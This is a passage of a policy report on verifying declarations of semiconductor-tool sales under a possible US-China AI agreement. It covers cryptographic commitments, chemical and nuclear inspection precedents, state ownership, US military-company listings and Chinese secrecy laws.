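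**Reading rooms.** Inspectors need to see invoices, delivery notes and customer names, but they could read these in a locked room at the factory and take away only serial numbers. A leak at the inspectorate's headquarters would then reveal much less. But many checks depend on comparing records from different places. Inspectors could not compare ASML's delivery notes in the Netherlands directly with Zeiss's in Germany, only the serial numbers copied out at each site. A company could also alter its papers between visits unless inspectors sealed the cabinet holding them.

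### Protections for the filing

Governments could publish shipment data after a delay of, say, two years, when most of the new buildings would already be in operation and rivals would know about them. The inspectorate would still see all the data immediately, so its own checks would be unaffected, but researchers and other governments would have to wait two years before they could spot a gap that it had missed. Using the invented figures from earlier, five hidden machines as fast as ASML's best could finish almost 580,000 wafers in that time.

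A cryptographic commitment would allow a toolmaker to file an entry without revealing it even to the inspectorate. It works like a sealed envelope whose contents the sender cannot change. The company writes the entry, adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters:

**commitment = H(entry, random number)**

The company files only the string that a formula produces from the entry's text and a random number. If inspectors later want to see the entry, the company gives them the text and the random number, and they run the formula again. A match proves that the company has not altered the entry, because finding a different text that produces the same string is practically impossible. The company would have to file the string before it knew which sites the inspectors would choose, so it could not change the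 entry to suit their choice.

Without the random number, a rival could guess the entry. With 60 possible fabs, 365 dates, 20 models and 1,000 serial numbers, there would be 438 million possible entries, and a laptop could try them all in minutes. A 128-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Commitments prove only that an entry is unchanged, so it could still be false. They also prevent an inspectorate from adding up a country's capacity, because it cannot read the sealed entries. The best compromise is probably to declare each machine's type, capability and country openly, and seal the customer's name and address. The inspectorate could then calculate each country's maximum output immediately, without revealing to rivals which company was expanding.

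Inspectors would have to open some entries to test them, and a small company would have little protection because the sample would reveal most of its customers. With the sample sizes calculated earlier, inspectors would open 14 of Aishengna's 20 entries, or 70 percent, but only 65 of ASML's 177, or 37 percent.

A different kind of commitment allows inspectors to check a total without opening the individual figures. Each fab that received machines would commit to its number *m* with a random number *r*:

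**C = gᵐ × hʳ**

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. If three fabs received 7, 6 and 5 machines, multiplying their commitments adds the exponents and gives a commitment to 18. If the fabs then reveal the sum of their random numbers, inspectors can confirm that the total matches the 18 machines the toolmaker said it shipped, without learning how many went to each fab. The fabs would have to add up the random numbers without disclosing them separately, because anyone who knew a fab's *r* could try small values of *m* until one fitted. The check also misses any machine that both the toolmaker and a fab leave out.

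*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy. The paper is mainly about tampering with chips during design and manufacture, but a neutral verifier could also read toolmakers' sealed entries and tell governments only whether the numbers matched. Governments would then depend on the verifier's judgement.

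### Why the chemical industry accepted inspection

Toolmakers would have the same fears that American chemical companies had about the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets through declarations and inspections among the companies' main concerns. According to the GAO, the US congressional auditor, the CWC was the first arms control treaty to directly affect a substantial part of American industry, involving more than 300 companies.

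The convention addresses these fears in a separate set of rules, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), may require only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by chance that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only relevant facts. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW has also set out how to grade information by the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone else.

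The annex is weaker on what happens after a leak. The OPCW's head must investigate, can discipline the person responsible, and in serious cases can waive that person's legal immunity. But the OPCW is not liable, so a company could not recover its losses from it. ASML would have good reason to object, because it has already won $845 million that it could not collect. One remedy would be a compensation fund paid for by the member states.

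The chemical industry's support came with conditions, as the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) wanted rules that protected business secrets, kept competition fair and applied everywhere. In the UK, the convention took effect after intensive consultation with the chemical industry, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department. By 2023 companies were objecting to the workload. One of ICCA's two comments on verification that year was that inspectors returned too often to plants with good records, and it asked for more visits to countries that had not hosted one for a long time (ICCA, 2023). This is good evidence that companies can tolerate inspection, but it does not show how Chinese companies felt, because ICCA described its members as trade bodies from Japan, Australia and New Zealand, Europe and the Americas.

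### Why the United States rejected inspection of biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, and the Acronym Institute reported that about fifty countries supported completing the talks. The draft gave states a right to protect commercial proprietary information and, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, had an annex on confidentiality. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001.

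Secrecy was only one of the reasons the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave for opposing the protocol in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He also said that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, that visits would almost never find a hidden weapons programme, and that the protocol would endanger research on defences against biological weapons. He concluded that the risks to companies had no corresponding benefit, but many other governments disagreed.

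Mahley argued that almost anything in a biological plant could be a trade secret. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market and its likely profit, and even an ordinary arrangement of equipment may give it an advantage. Companies would therefore have to use the protections constantly, and even then could not rule out that inspectors had inferred something from what they saw. Using the protections could also make an innocent company look guilty, and rivals could exploit this by making false allegations.

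For inspection purposes, lithography is much closer to chemistry than to biology. Mahley explained that the CWC worked because economics confined certain chemicals to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so any undeclared plant would be suspicious. There are even fewer lithography plants. They are harder to recognise from outside, but they need special lenses, so they are difficult to hide from anyone who can see the lens suppliers' records. Etching-tool makers fall somewhere in between, since they have more products and can move final assembly more easily.

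His warning that protections can create suspicion does apply to toolmakers. If Aishengna covered most of its machines and ASML covered few, Western governments might assume that Aishengna was cheating when it only wanted to hide poor overlay accuracy. The agreement should therefore list in advance which parts any company may cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security already gives American chemical plants similar guidance, telling them to identify their confidential information before inspectors arrive.

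The hardest problem is the one Mahley raised about capacity. Managed access protects secrets that have nothing to do with compliance, but under an AI agreement a fab's capacity is both a trade secret and the main thing inspectors need to know. Negotiators could keep it from competitors and the public, but TSMC and SMIC would both still have to trust the inspectorate's staff with their expansion plans.

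## State ownership and the credibility of a declaration

In many sales of Chinese tools, state companies would be both seller and buyer. Two of them own Shanghai Aishengna, and The Straits Times reports that its first machines should go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. All three have state shareholders, and the city of Shanghai controls Hua Hong as well as Aishengna. A Western negotiator could argue that matching declarations from such companies prove very little:

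1. Inspectors trust a declared sale more when the seller and the buyer report it separately and their reports match.
2. A match is good evidence only if the two companies would find it hard to agree on a lie.
3. When ASML sells to a Chinese fab, one record is in the Netherlands and the other is in China. The Dutch government has no reason to help China hide a machine, so a shared lie is unlikely.
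4. When Aishengna sells to Hua Hong, the same government has authority over both companies and can tell them what to file.
5. A match between Aishengna and Hua Hong is therefore weaker evidence than a match between ASML and a Chinese fab.

### What a matching record is worth

The difference can be large. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that China is hiding lithography machines, and then find that the seller's and buyer's filings match. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If nobody is cheating, the filings match 95 percent of the time, and late paperwork accounts for the rest. If someone is cheating, they match only when the second company backs up the first company's lie. If the chance of that is *m*, the probability of cheating after a match is:

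**(0.2 × m) ÷ (0.2 × m + 0.8 × 0.95)**

| Records | Chance that the second company backs up the lie | Probability of cheating after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Partly coordinated | 50 percent | 11.6 percent |
| Fully coordinated | 95 percent | 20 percent |

If the records are independent, a match lowers the estimated probability that China is cheating from 20 percent to less than 3 percent. If the records are fully coordinated, the estimate stays at 20 percent, because the filings would match just as often whether or not China was cheating.

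Fully coordinating a false declaration is difficult, though. Baker argues that self-reporting helps even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For instance, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was filtering acid.

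To hide the sale of a lithography machine, the companies might have to falsify six sets of records: the maker's accounts, the fab's accounts, the haulier's invoices, the lens store's inventory, the engineers' travel claims and the service log. Hiding three machines would then mean falsifying 18 sets. If each set has a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. A ministry that reviewed all the records before inspectors arrived would remove many of the mistakes, and inspectors would find the rest only if they opened the right files.

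### Ownership and control

State ownership matters less to the argument than it first appears. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, state-owned enterprises provided 69 percent of the five big foreign toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024, so most cross-border sales also have a state buyer. ASML's records are still useful, because Beijing cannot tell ASML what to write in them. It also makes little difference that the committee calls SiCarrier state-owned while other sources call it Huawei-backed, because Chinese authorities could pressure it either way.

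A foreign seller and a Chinese buyer can also share an interest in completing the sale. The committee suggests that between 2023 and 2024 Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer companies that were replacing them and were not yet restricted by Washington. It does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Still, the possibility is a reason to compare ASML's filings with Dutch customs records as well as with the buyer's filings.

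### State-owned operators under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with state-owned operators for decades. State-owned companies run reactors in Sweden and South Korea, and a government agency runs Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons covers all peaceful nuclear material on a state's territory, whoever owns it. The state keeps records of this material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements.

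IAEA safeguards allow for the possibility that the state is lying. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms lists ways to conceal missing material, such as overstating shipments, understating production, and replacing real items with dummies. An operator can also borrow material from another facility in the same country while inspectors are visiting. To plan inspections, the IAEA works out how a state could technically obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to.

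Two state-backed fabs could borrow equipment from each other in a similar way. They could not move a lithography machine for an afternoon, but they might be able to move some etching chambers. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both fabs on the same day and comparing serial numbers.

Baker found no sign that any state had tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under the standard agreement, regardless of who owned the facility. The failures were at undeclared sites. Iran's agreement with the IAEA includes the usual clause on independent measurements, but those measurements could not reveal facilities that Iran kept secret. By analogy, government control over both seller and buyer is most dangerous when neither company declares a machine.

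The standard agreement gives some support to the Western negotiator's argument. In deciding how often to inspect a facility, the IAEA considers how far its operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system. It also considers how much nuclear material the country exchanges with other states, and any checks the agency has made on those exchanges. But neither test depends on ownership, since any plant, state-owned or private, could keep its own accounts or let a ministry fill in its forms.

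The agreement also limits total inspection time. For a plant that processes plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the usual maximum is 30 × √E person-days a year, where *E* is the amount of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more enriched uranium. A plant with 400 effective kilograms would face at most 600 person-days, whether it belonged to a ministry or to private shareholders. An agreement on chipmaking tools could similarly set a maximum based on a factory's output and let inspectors use more of that time at factories whose records were less independent.

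The analogy with nuclear safeguards has limits. As nuclear-weapon states, China and the United States have never had to put their whole nuclear industries under the standard safeguards agreement. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh and sample uranium, while an inspector who checks a machine's serial number has to rely on the label being accurate.

### Intel and the US government

China could raise the same doubt about American companies. When Applied Materials sells an etching tool to Intel for a fab in Arizona, both companies are subject to American law, and the US government could press both to hide the sale. The US government also owns part of Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake, according to Intel. It funded the purchase with $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

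The government gets no board seat with its stake and must vote with the board on most matters, according to BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel*. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent.

The government's percentage stake has since fallen. In August 2026 Intel raised $20 billion by selling about 210.5 million new shares, according to International Business Times' *Intel Faces Challenges Amid $20 Billion Share Sale and Apple's Shift Away from Intel Macs* (2026), and the government did not take part. That sale alone would have reduced the stake to about 9.4 percent, and any other new shares would have reduced it further. At the end of October the government's shares were worth about $28.5 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel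 stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026).

The US government's passive stake of less than 10 percent in Intel is very different from Shanghai's full ownership of Aishengna, but the US government has influence over Intel even without a board seat. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan, Intel's chief executive, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before the company announced its August share sale, and that Lutnick approved of the idea.

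Private ownership did not protect Intel from government pressure either. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) uses newly unsealed court documents to argue that the government got its stake by threatening the company. It adds that the government has acquired stakes in dozens of other public companies. The article is openly hostile to the deal, but its main evidence comes from those documents.

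That evidence became public because shareholders sued. Chinese chip companies face much less outside scrutiny. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports that in 2024 China's semiconductor association told its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. China's commerce ministry has also blacklisted the research firm TechInsights for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei-designed chips through a third party. A false American declaration would therefore probably be easier to expose than a false Chinese one. But Beijing would be unlikely to accept lawsuits and newspapers as a substitute for inspection, and American courts can also keep documents secret.

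### Whether Beijing could order its companies to comply

State ownership might also make declarations more reliable. Beijing could order Aishengna to file, while Washington might have to fight a reluctant Applied Materials in court. There is some evidence that Chinese chip companies follow political orders even at a commercial cost. According to American Affairs, SMIC has faced pressure to make Huawei's most advanced chips by using ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

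But the article also describes a government struggling to coordinate its chip policy. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, want Huawei to lead the industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the state chip fund it oversees, which has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in its current phase, support a wider range of companies and think Huawei has too much influence. Ding's office was slow to issue directives, and officials at the fund have been cautious about spending since its corruption scandals.

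Huawei's network includes about 2,000 companies, and about 30 organisations in it work on advanced lithography. Huawei is also building its own chipmaking complex in Shenzhen and obtaining tools for it through several channels. It is privately held, and according to the article, outsiders know much less about its network than about SMIC.

An order to declare every tool would have to reach all these companies, as well as Shanghai's. A company in Shenzhen might hide a machine from a rival ministry, and China's declaration would then omit it without Beijing's knowledge. This may become less likely because, according to American Affairs, Ding and the planning agency have become more assertive in 2026.

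The more power Beijing has over its companies, the more easily it could make them all report accurately or all tell the same lie. If its control is weak, companies will accidentally leave more machines out of their declarations, but a coordinated lie is more likely to fail, perhaps because an official who resents Huawei's influence leaks the real figures. Inspectors should therefore check state-owned companies at least as closely as others. But Beijing would find it harder to blame a missing declaration on a company that the state owns.

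### Extra checks for domestic sales

Inspectors should check declarations more thoroughly when one government has authority over both the seller and the buyer. They need evidence which that government cannot fabricate.

The most serious risk is that both companies leave a machine out of their filings. The best defence is to count machines as they leave the factory. In the example with fully coordinated records, if a gate count missed a hidden shipment 20 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, then matching filings and a gate count that found nothing would lower the probability of cheating from 20 percent to just under 5 percent. A lens supplier's records could have a similar effect, but only if the government did not control the supplier.

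The two companies could also declare a machine but give a false address. Inspectors could detect this by reading serial numbers at the fab, checking a larger share of domestic deliveries than of imports. A procedure like the IAEA's for large exports of nuclear material would also help. The exporting state normally gives notice at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping, so that inspectors can identify and seal it. The importing state also gives notice, so that inspectors can check the material when it is unpacked. These checks must not delay the shipment. For chipmaking tools, this procedure would be most useful for domestic sales, which leave no record abroad.

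Negotiators could write these checks into the agreement without mentioning China or state ownership. Whenever a covered tool's seller and buyer were in the same country, the seller would give two weeks' notice. Inspectors could then count shipments at the gate, seal the crates and attend the unpacking. The rule would apply to Applied Materials' sales to Intel in Arizona and Tokyo Electron's sales in Japan as well as Aishengna's sales to SMIC. For etching and deposition tools, inspectors could follow a random sample of chambers instead of keeping a permanent count at the gate.

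For lithography, however, this rule would fall almost entirely on China, because ASML exports nearly all its machines. China would probably object that the Dutch and American governments are allies and could agree to hide a sale from ASML to Intel. The objection would be reasonable, because the case for trusting ASML's records depends on the seller's and buyer's governments having opposed interests, which they may not have even when the sale crosses a border.

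It would be better to require the extra checks for every sale unless the seller and buyer are on opposite sides of the agreement. ASML's 2024 figures imply that about 83 of its 173 immersion and EUV machines went to customers outside China. If one inspector spent two days at each end of a delivery, checking those machines would take 332 person-days a year, and checking the 20 that Aishengna plans for 2027 would take 80. The delivery checks would therefore need only about two full-time inspectors, not counting gate monitoring at both companies, so Western governments would have little reason to insist on the narrower rule.

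## Military-civil fusion, sanctions and state secrets

Even with identical delivery checks, a Chinese toolmaker would take a risk that ASML would not. The United States restricts trade with companies that it links to China's armed forces, and a truthful declaration could help it identify more such companies. An employee who answered an inspector's questions could also be breaking China's secrecy laws.

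### What military-civil fusion covers

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. Chinese policy documents say that private companies should find it easier to win defence contracts and that military laboratories should pass on inventions with commercial uses. Planners are also meant to agree on common technical standards and build infrastructure that both sides can use. These documents are mostly instructions to officials, so they do not show that a given company has done military work.

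US agencies read China's military-civil fusion policy broadly. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026), a company qualifies if it belongs to or is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or other bodies under China's Central Military Commission. It also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry.

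The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives reasons for each listing, and some are thin. The Pentagon listed the navigation company Geosun partly because it had received a military production licence. But the only reason given for listing the drone maker Autel Robotics was that it is a "Little Giant", a government award for specialised smaller firms that thousands of companies hold. In many other cases, the Pentagon relied on ties to the agency that manages state-owned companies or to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That ministry oversees the state chip fund, so the Pentagon could probably make a similar case against most large Chinese toolmakers.

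Scholars dispute that the policy reaches this far. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often treated the policy's goals as achievements, when barriers still kept many private companies out of defence work. Officials who take the broader view answer that the party can demand a company's help at any time, so a lack of military sales proves little. A toolmaker deciding what to declare would have to plan for officials taking the broader view, and could not know which customer or grant would put it on a list.

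### Where the four toolmakers stand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gives the reason for SMEE's Entity List designation, and its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives the reasons for Naura's and SiCarrier's.

| Company | Entity List | Reason given for the Entity List | Pentagon's military list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE | Since December 2022 | Acquiring and trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization" | Not on the June 2026 list |
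| Naura | Since December 2024, with eight other companies that share its name | Helping to develop or produce chips for military use | Not on the June 2026 list |
| SiCarrier | Since December 2024 | "Significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's support for domestic production of advanced chips, which the military would use | Not on the June 2026 list |
| AMEC | Not among the December 2024 additions | None | Listed January to June 2021 and January to December 2024; not on the June 2026 list |

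Sellers need a licence to supply SMEE, Naura or SiCarrier with anything covered by US export rules, and the bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so the three companies' absence from it does not clear them of military ties. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten companies because they did not operate in the country, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026).

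A committee from several US departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American interests, but it can remove one only by unanimous vote. Allowing checks does not protect a company from being listed. On the day the bureau listed SMEE, it also took SMEE off a separate list of companies whose use of American goods it had been unable to verify. According to DIGITIMES, the bureau said that the new listing had nothing to do with China preventing checks.

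### AMEC's two listings

On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon put AMEC on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" under Section 1237 of an earlier law. Section 1237 allowed the president to use emergency economic powers against such companies, while Section 1260H requires only that the Pentagon publish their names (DLA Piper, 2026). The Pentagon removed AMEC on 3 June 2021. In its announcement in Yicai Global's *AMEC was successfully removed from the U.S. Department of Defense's list* (2024), the company attributes the removal to more than four months of argument. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the removal followed a lawsuit.

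The Pentagon listed AMEC again on 31 January 2024, this time under Section 1260H. That August, AMEC sued in the federal district court in Washington. It claimed that the Pentagon was confused about AMEC's independence from the Chinese military and had no "adequate justification" for the listing. It also argued that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure Congress set, which included submitting classified and unclassified versions of the list.

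Four months later the Pentagon removed AMEC. The Federal Register's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024) attributes the decision to "current information" and does not mention the lawsuit, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon had learned something new or expected to lose in court.

For most of 2024, the Pentagon called AMEC a military company while the Bureau of Industry and Security treated it as a trusted buyer. AMEC belonged to the bureau's Validated End-User programme, which allows approved sites abroad to receive certain American goods without individual licences. The bureau ended AMEC's membership on 2 December 2024 at the company's request, and the Pentagon stopped calling AMEC a military company 16 days later.

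The Pentagon does not seem to have listed AMEC since. The company is not on the June 2026 list or among those the Pentagon removed from the January 2025 edition.

A third listing would hurt AMEC more than the second did. Americans can still generally do business with a company on the Pentagon's list, but Congress has added consequences, including limits on Pentagon purchases that take effect in 2026 and 2027. The Pentagon is also barred from signing contracts with companies whose lobbyists represent a listed company. Under the COINS Act, the president must report to Congress every two years on whether any listed company belongs on the Treasury's investment blacklist, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* warns that listed companies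 also face a higher risk of Commerce Department restrictions.

### How other companies fared in court

The drug-services company WuXi AppTec won its removal from the Pentagon's list in November 2026, five months after being added. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), a judge found that officials had mistaken the share of an investment fund's money invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned.

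The memory-chip maker CXMT, a likely customer for Aishengna's machines, is still suing to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to Reuters' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, CXMT says in its lawsuit that it spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information to show that it did not belong on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a notice that would have removed CXMT but withdrew it the same day, and in June it kept the company on the list.

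Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, sees the recent rulings as evidence that American judges will examine the Pentagon's reasons, according to ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). But two of the companies he cites, the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, were still on the June list. A toolmaker could not count on a court to protect it after an honest filing and, given CXMT's account, would have little reason to volunteer information.

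### What a truthful filing would give away

A declaration from AMIES, which SMEE spun off, would be risky. Kharon reported that the machine AMIES celebrated as its 500th was bound for SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2020. AMIES itself was not subject to the same controls when Kharon investigated. If the agreement covered packaging tools, a truthful filing would give the date, serial number and destination of every such sale.

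Selling a Chinese machine to SJ Semiconductor does not by itself violate American law, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has listed companies for their dealings with others already on its list. In December 2024 it added a group of companies, including the chip-testing firm AccoTest, because they might divert American goods to listed companies. It also added two research companies, one of them part of SMIC, for acquiring or trying to acquire American tools that could help listed companies make advanced chips.

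Suppliers are at risk too. The same rule added gas suppliers, a flowmeter company and an optics company, Changguang Jizhi, which the bureau grouped with SiCarrier. It also added Dongfang, the Beijing company from the XTAL case, for developing lithography technology with fabs that make chips for military use. The bureau compiled this list without any declarations, so a filing might add little to what it knows about Naura, but it would add much more about Aishengna and the Shenzhen EUV project, whose suppliers are mostly unknown.

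A simple calculation shows how this could encourage cheating. Suppose that naming a lens supplier carries a probability *s* that Washington will sanction it, which would cost the toolmaker an amount *L*. Hiding the machine carries a probability *q* that inspectors will find out, and then a penalty *F*. Ignoring any other benefit of cheating, honesty is cheaper only if:

**q × F > s × L**

With invented figures of 30 percent for *s*, $500 million for *L* and 60 percent for *q*, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million. If the agreement cut the risk of sanctions to 6 percent, a penalty above $50 million would be enough. A very small penalty would make ASML name its lens supplier, because the United States is very unlikely to sanction Zeiss.

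Disclosure can also hurt Western companies. ASML and four others gave the House Select Committee on the CCP figures on their sales to China, and the committee used them to argue for tighter limits on those sales. But these companies stood to lose some of their customers, while a Chinese toolmaker could lose access to American parts for its whole business.

### Keeping declarations out of sanctions decisions

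The agreement could allow governments to use declarations only to check compliance. Congress would then forbid the Commerce Department and the Pentagon from citing a filing as grounds for a listing. But an official who learned from a filing which company makes Aishengna's lenses could look up that company's owners in Chinese corporate records, as Kharon did with AMIES, and cite those records instead.

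Such a rule would be difficult to enforce in court. WuXi AppTec could ask a judge to review the Pentagon's evidence, but Congress has exempted Entity List decisions from most ordinary court review. A supplier added to that list because of a filing might have no effective way to challenge the decision. A later Congress could also repeal the rule or demand the filings. Its members could argue that the law requires the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies, and that the Pentagon would be ignoring evidence it already had.

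Withholding suppliers' names would protect the companies better, because officials would have no names to misuse. The sealed entries described earlier for customers would also work for suppliers. US officials would learn, for example, that China had built 20 immersion machines, but not who made the lenses.

Confidentiality would be hard to maintain once inspectors found a discrepancy. A government that demanded a challenge inspection would have to name a site and would want to know what the inspectors found there. Opponents in Congress could say that the United States had agreed to keep the names of Chinese military suppliers from its own government. An international inspectorate would normally have legal immunity, so American courts could not easily force it to disclose names. Western toolmakers would not have this immunity, and prosecutors could demand any records they held about Chinese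 customers.

The United States could also freeze new listings based on filings. The Affiliates Rule, the ownership test for the Entity List, is a partial precedent for trading sanctions relief for something else. Washington suspended the rule in exchange for a pause in China's export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). But the latest extension of the suspension lasts only two months, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can reinstate the rule without further notice. Few companies would permanently reveal their suppliers in return for such a short promise.

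A freeze on new listings would also have to cover the Affiliates Rule, which restricts unlisted companies if listed owners hold at least 50 percent of them. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so holdings of 30 and 20 percent would reach the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). If the rule took effect again, a declaration that revealed a supplier's owners could expose the supplier to restrictions without any new decision in Washington.

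It would be difficult to prove that a company was sanctioned because of information in a declaration, but cryptographic commitments could help. Before the first declarations arrived, Washington would list the companies it already suspected and give the inspectorate only a hash of the list. If it later sanctioned one of those companies, it could reveal the list to prove that it had suspected the company beforehand. For any other company, it would have to convince a neutral panel that its evidence didn't come from the declarations. The method would become less useful over time, because more of the evidence would come from new intelligence that the government might refuse to share.

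A freeze would also need action by Congress. Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to revise its list at least once a year, and a court could rule that the president cannot suspend that duty. The MATCH Act would restrict named companies by statute, which a presidential freeze could not prevent. The Pentagon never explained why it withdrew its February notice about CXMT, but the reversal suggests that even small concessions may not last.

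The best option is probably to withhold supplier names and pass a law requiring a unanimous vote to sanction any company that a declaration identifies. The committee already requires a unanimous vote to remove a company from the list. The United States could still act against a company that was arming the PLA if every department agreed. The law should also exempt the inspectorate's own equipment from export licensing. Otherwise, inspectors might need an American licence to install a US-made camera at SMEE, and the bureau would review the application with a presumption of denial.

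### Chinese laws that would need exceptions

China revised its State Secrets Law in 2024. The law protects matters of "national security and interests" that officials have classified, limiting who may know them for a set period. It covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, and companies need official approval to share them with foreigners. The revision also created rules for "work secrets", which are not classified but could do harm if they leaked.

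An official could therefore classify the name of the Shenzhen project's lens supplier the day before an inspection, and an employee who then gave inspectors the name could be prosecuted. A general promise to cooperate would not solve this, because local officials would still decide what was secret. The exception should list the fields on the declaration form and bar anyone from classifying them. It should also protect employees who answer questions about those fields.

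Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies without official approval. The article might not apply directly to an international inspectorate, which is neither a court nor a law enforcement body. It would be more likely to apply if the inspectorate shared its files with the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. China therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to insist on limits to how governments use the data.

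The same article lets Chinese authorities answer foreign requests under a treaty, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A ratified agreement could therefore provide the approval in advance. It should also exempt declarations from the security assessment that China requires before "important data" leaves the country, since a delay in that assessment could hold up every filing.

Declarations and inspections could also expose companies to lawsuits under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021). Article 12 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, foreign countries' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets anyone harmed sue in a Chinese court. If Naura declared a valve supplier and the United States then sanctioned it, the supplier could accuse Naura of helping. Naura could answer that its government had ordered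 it to file, but an explicit exception for declarations and inspections would be safer.

Western companies in China would need the same exception. ASML's engineers already face conflicting demands if export controls require them to stop servicing a Chinese fab, because the fab could claim that they are helping a foreign government enforce its sanctions. The fab could also complain if they reported its machines to an inspectorate.

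China could probably change its laws faster than the United States could. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies major treaties and amends most laws, so it could approve the agreement and the exceptions together. But Beijing would have little reason to remove these protections while American agencies could still use the declarations to choose sanctions targets. The two countries' legal changes would therefore have to take effect on the same day.

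### Western tools in defence chip production

Western toolmakers serve military customers too. The US government bought its stake in Intel partly with money from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. The first grant under the 2022 CHIPS Act went to the defence contractor BAE Systems, to replace ageing tools at a New Hampshire fab that makes chips for the F-35 fighter. If Beijing applied the Pentagon's standards to Intel, it could point to government funding, partial government ownership and military work. It could accuse Intel's equipment suppliers of supporting American military-civil fusion on much the same grounds.

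Beijing can retaliate too. After the June 2026 list, China's finance ministry barred government purchases from 46 American companies, exempting American-invested companies established in China. The notice appears in Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026). A declaration from Applied Materials or Lam Research that named defence fabs could help China choose its next targets. Limits on how governments use the data should therefore bind both sides. The consequences would still be unequal, because American chipmakers depend much less on Chinese tools than Chinese chipmakers do on American parts.

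The United States would probably ask to exclude defence fabs from inspection altogether, as it already excludes sites of direct national security significance from the nuclear inspections it accepts from the IAEA. An unlimited exclusion would ruin the agreement, because China could declare that any SMIC fab served the PLA and keep inspectors out of the places most likely to make chips for military AI.

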